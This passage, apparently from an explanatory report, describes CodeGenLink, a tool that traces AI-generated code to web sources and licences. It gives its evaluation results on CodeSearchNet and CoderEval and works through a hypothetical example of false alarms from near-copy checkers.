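The tool uses a language model to search the web for pages related to the user's code, then extracts code from those pages and compares it with the user's. The user can filter the results by text similarity, with the clone detector CCFinderSW, or both. For GitHub pages, the tool then looks up the repository's licence. For other sites, it uses the site's general terms or searches the page for licence names.

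The text filter scores the similarity of two programs' token counts from 0 to 1. If punctuation counts as tokens, the two versions of Function A score 0.59, which meets a cutoff of 0.5 but not 0.6. If the tool ignores punctuation, the score falls to about 0.14. The clone detector is therefore the better choice for someone worried about renamed copies.

Bifolco and colleagues tested the tool on 201 Java and Python tasks from two collections, CodeSearchNet and CoderEval. Without the filters, most of the links were of little use:

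| | CodeSearchNet | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 101 | 100 |
| Links found | 278 | 263 |
| Links that reviewers judged highly relevant | 29 | 14 |
| Snippets with a highly relevant link | 26 | 11 |

Filtering made the links much more relevant overall. With the clone detector's cutoff at 0.5, 88% of the remaining CodeSearchNet links and 90% of the remaining CoderEval links were relevant. At 0.8, all of them were. The text filter was less precise on CodeSearchNet, where 58% of the remaining links were relevant at a cutoff of 0.5 and 81% at 0.8.

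These figures measure precision, the share of reported links that are correct. The researchers couldn't measure recall, the share of true sources that the tool finds, because nobody knows the true sources of most generated code. The CodeSearchNet tasks also favoured the tool, because the researchers chose them from earlier work in which each task had at least one relevant link.

CodeGenLink found a licence for only about 44% of the links. It often failed because the link led to a blog or tutorial without clear terms. Of the 240 licences it found, reviewers judged 223 (93%) correct. Some errors occurred because the tool picked up a web page's licence instead of the code's.

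The tool is useful for finding possible sources, but it can't show whether a match is the original, a repost or another AI's output. The user still has to check each match's history and licence.

### What a checker might find in 10,000 suggestions

Near-copies are probably uncommon, so even a fairly accurate checker produces many false alarms. Suppose a team has accepted 10,000 suggestions, and 100 of them are near-copies of earlier code. A checker that ignores identifier names finds 80% of the near-copies and wrongly flags 2% of the other suggestions. A stricter checker that looks for exact text finds only 10% of the near-copies but wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of real products.

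| | Ignores names, 1% near-copies | Exact text, 1% near-copies | Ignores names, 0.1% near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies present | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Found | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| Missed | 20 | 90 | 2 |
| Wrongly flagged | 198 | 10 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 50% | 4% |

The exact-text checker misses 90 near-copies, while the other checker misses 20. The exact-text checker still looks better to someone who sees only the flags, because half of its flags are correct. The other checker gives the team 278 flags to examine, which takes about 23 hours at five minutes each.

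Some of the 80 near-copies will also be standard code like Function B, which needs no action. If half are, the team works 23 hours to find 40 functions that need a closer look. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the team does with the code. It could start by checking the flags in programs it sends to customers, and leave internal scripts until someone wants to release them.
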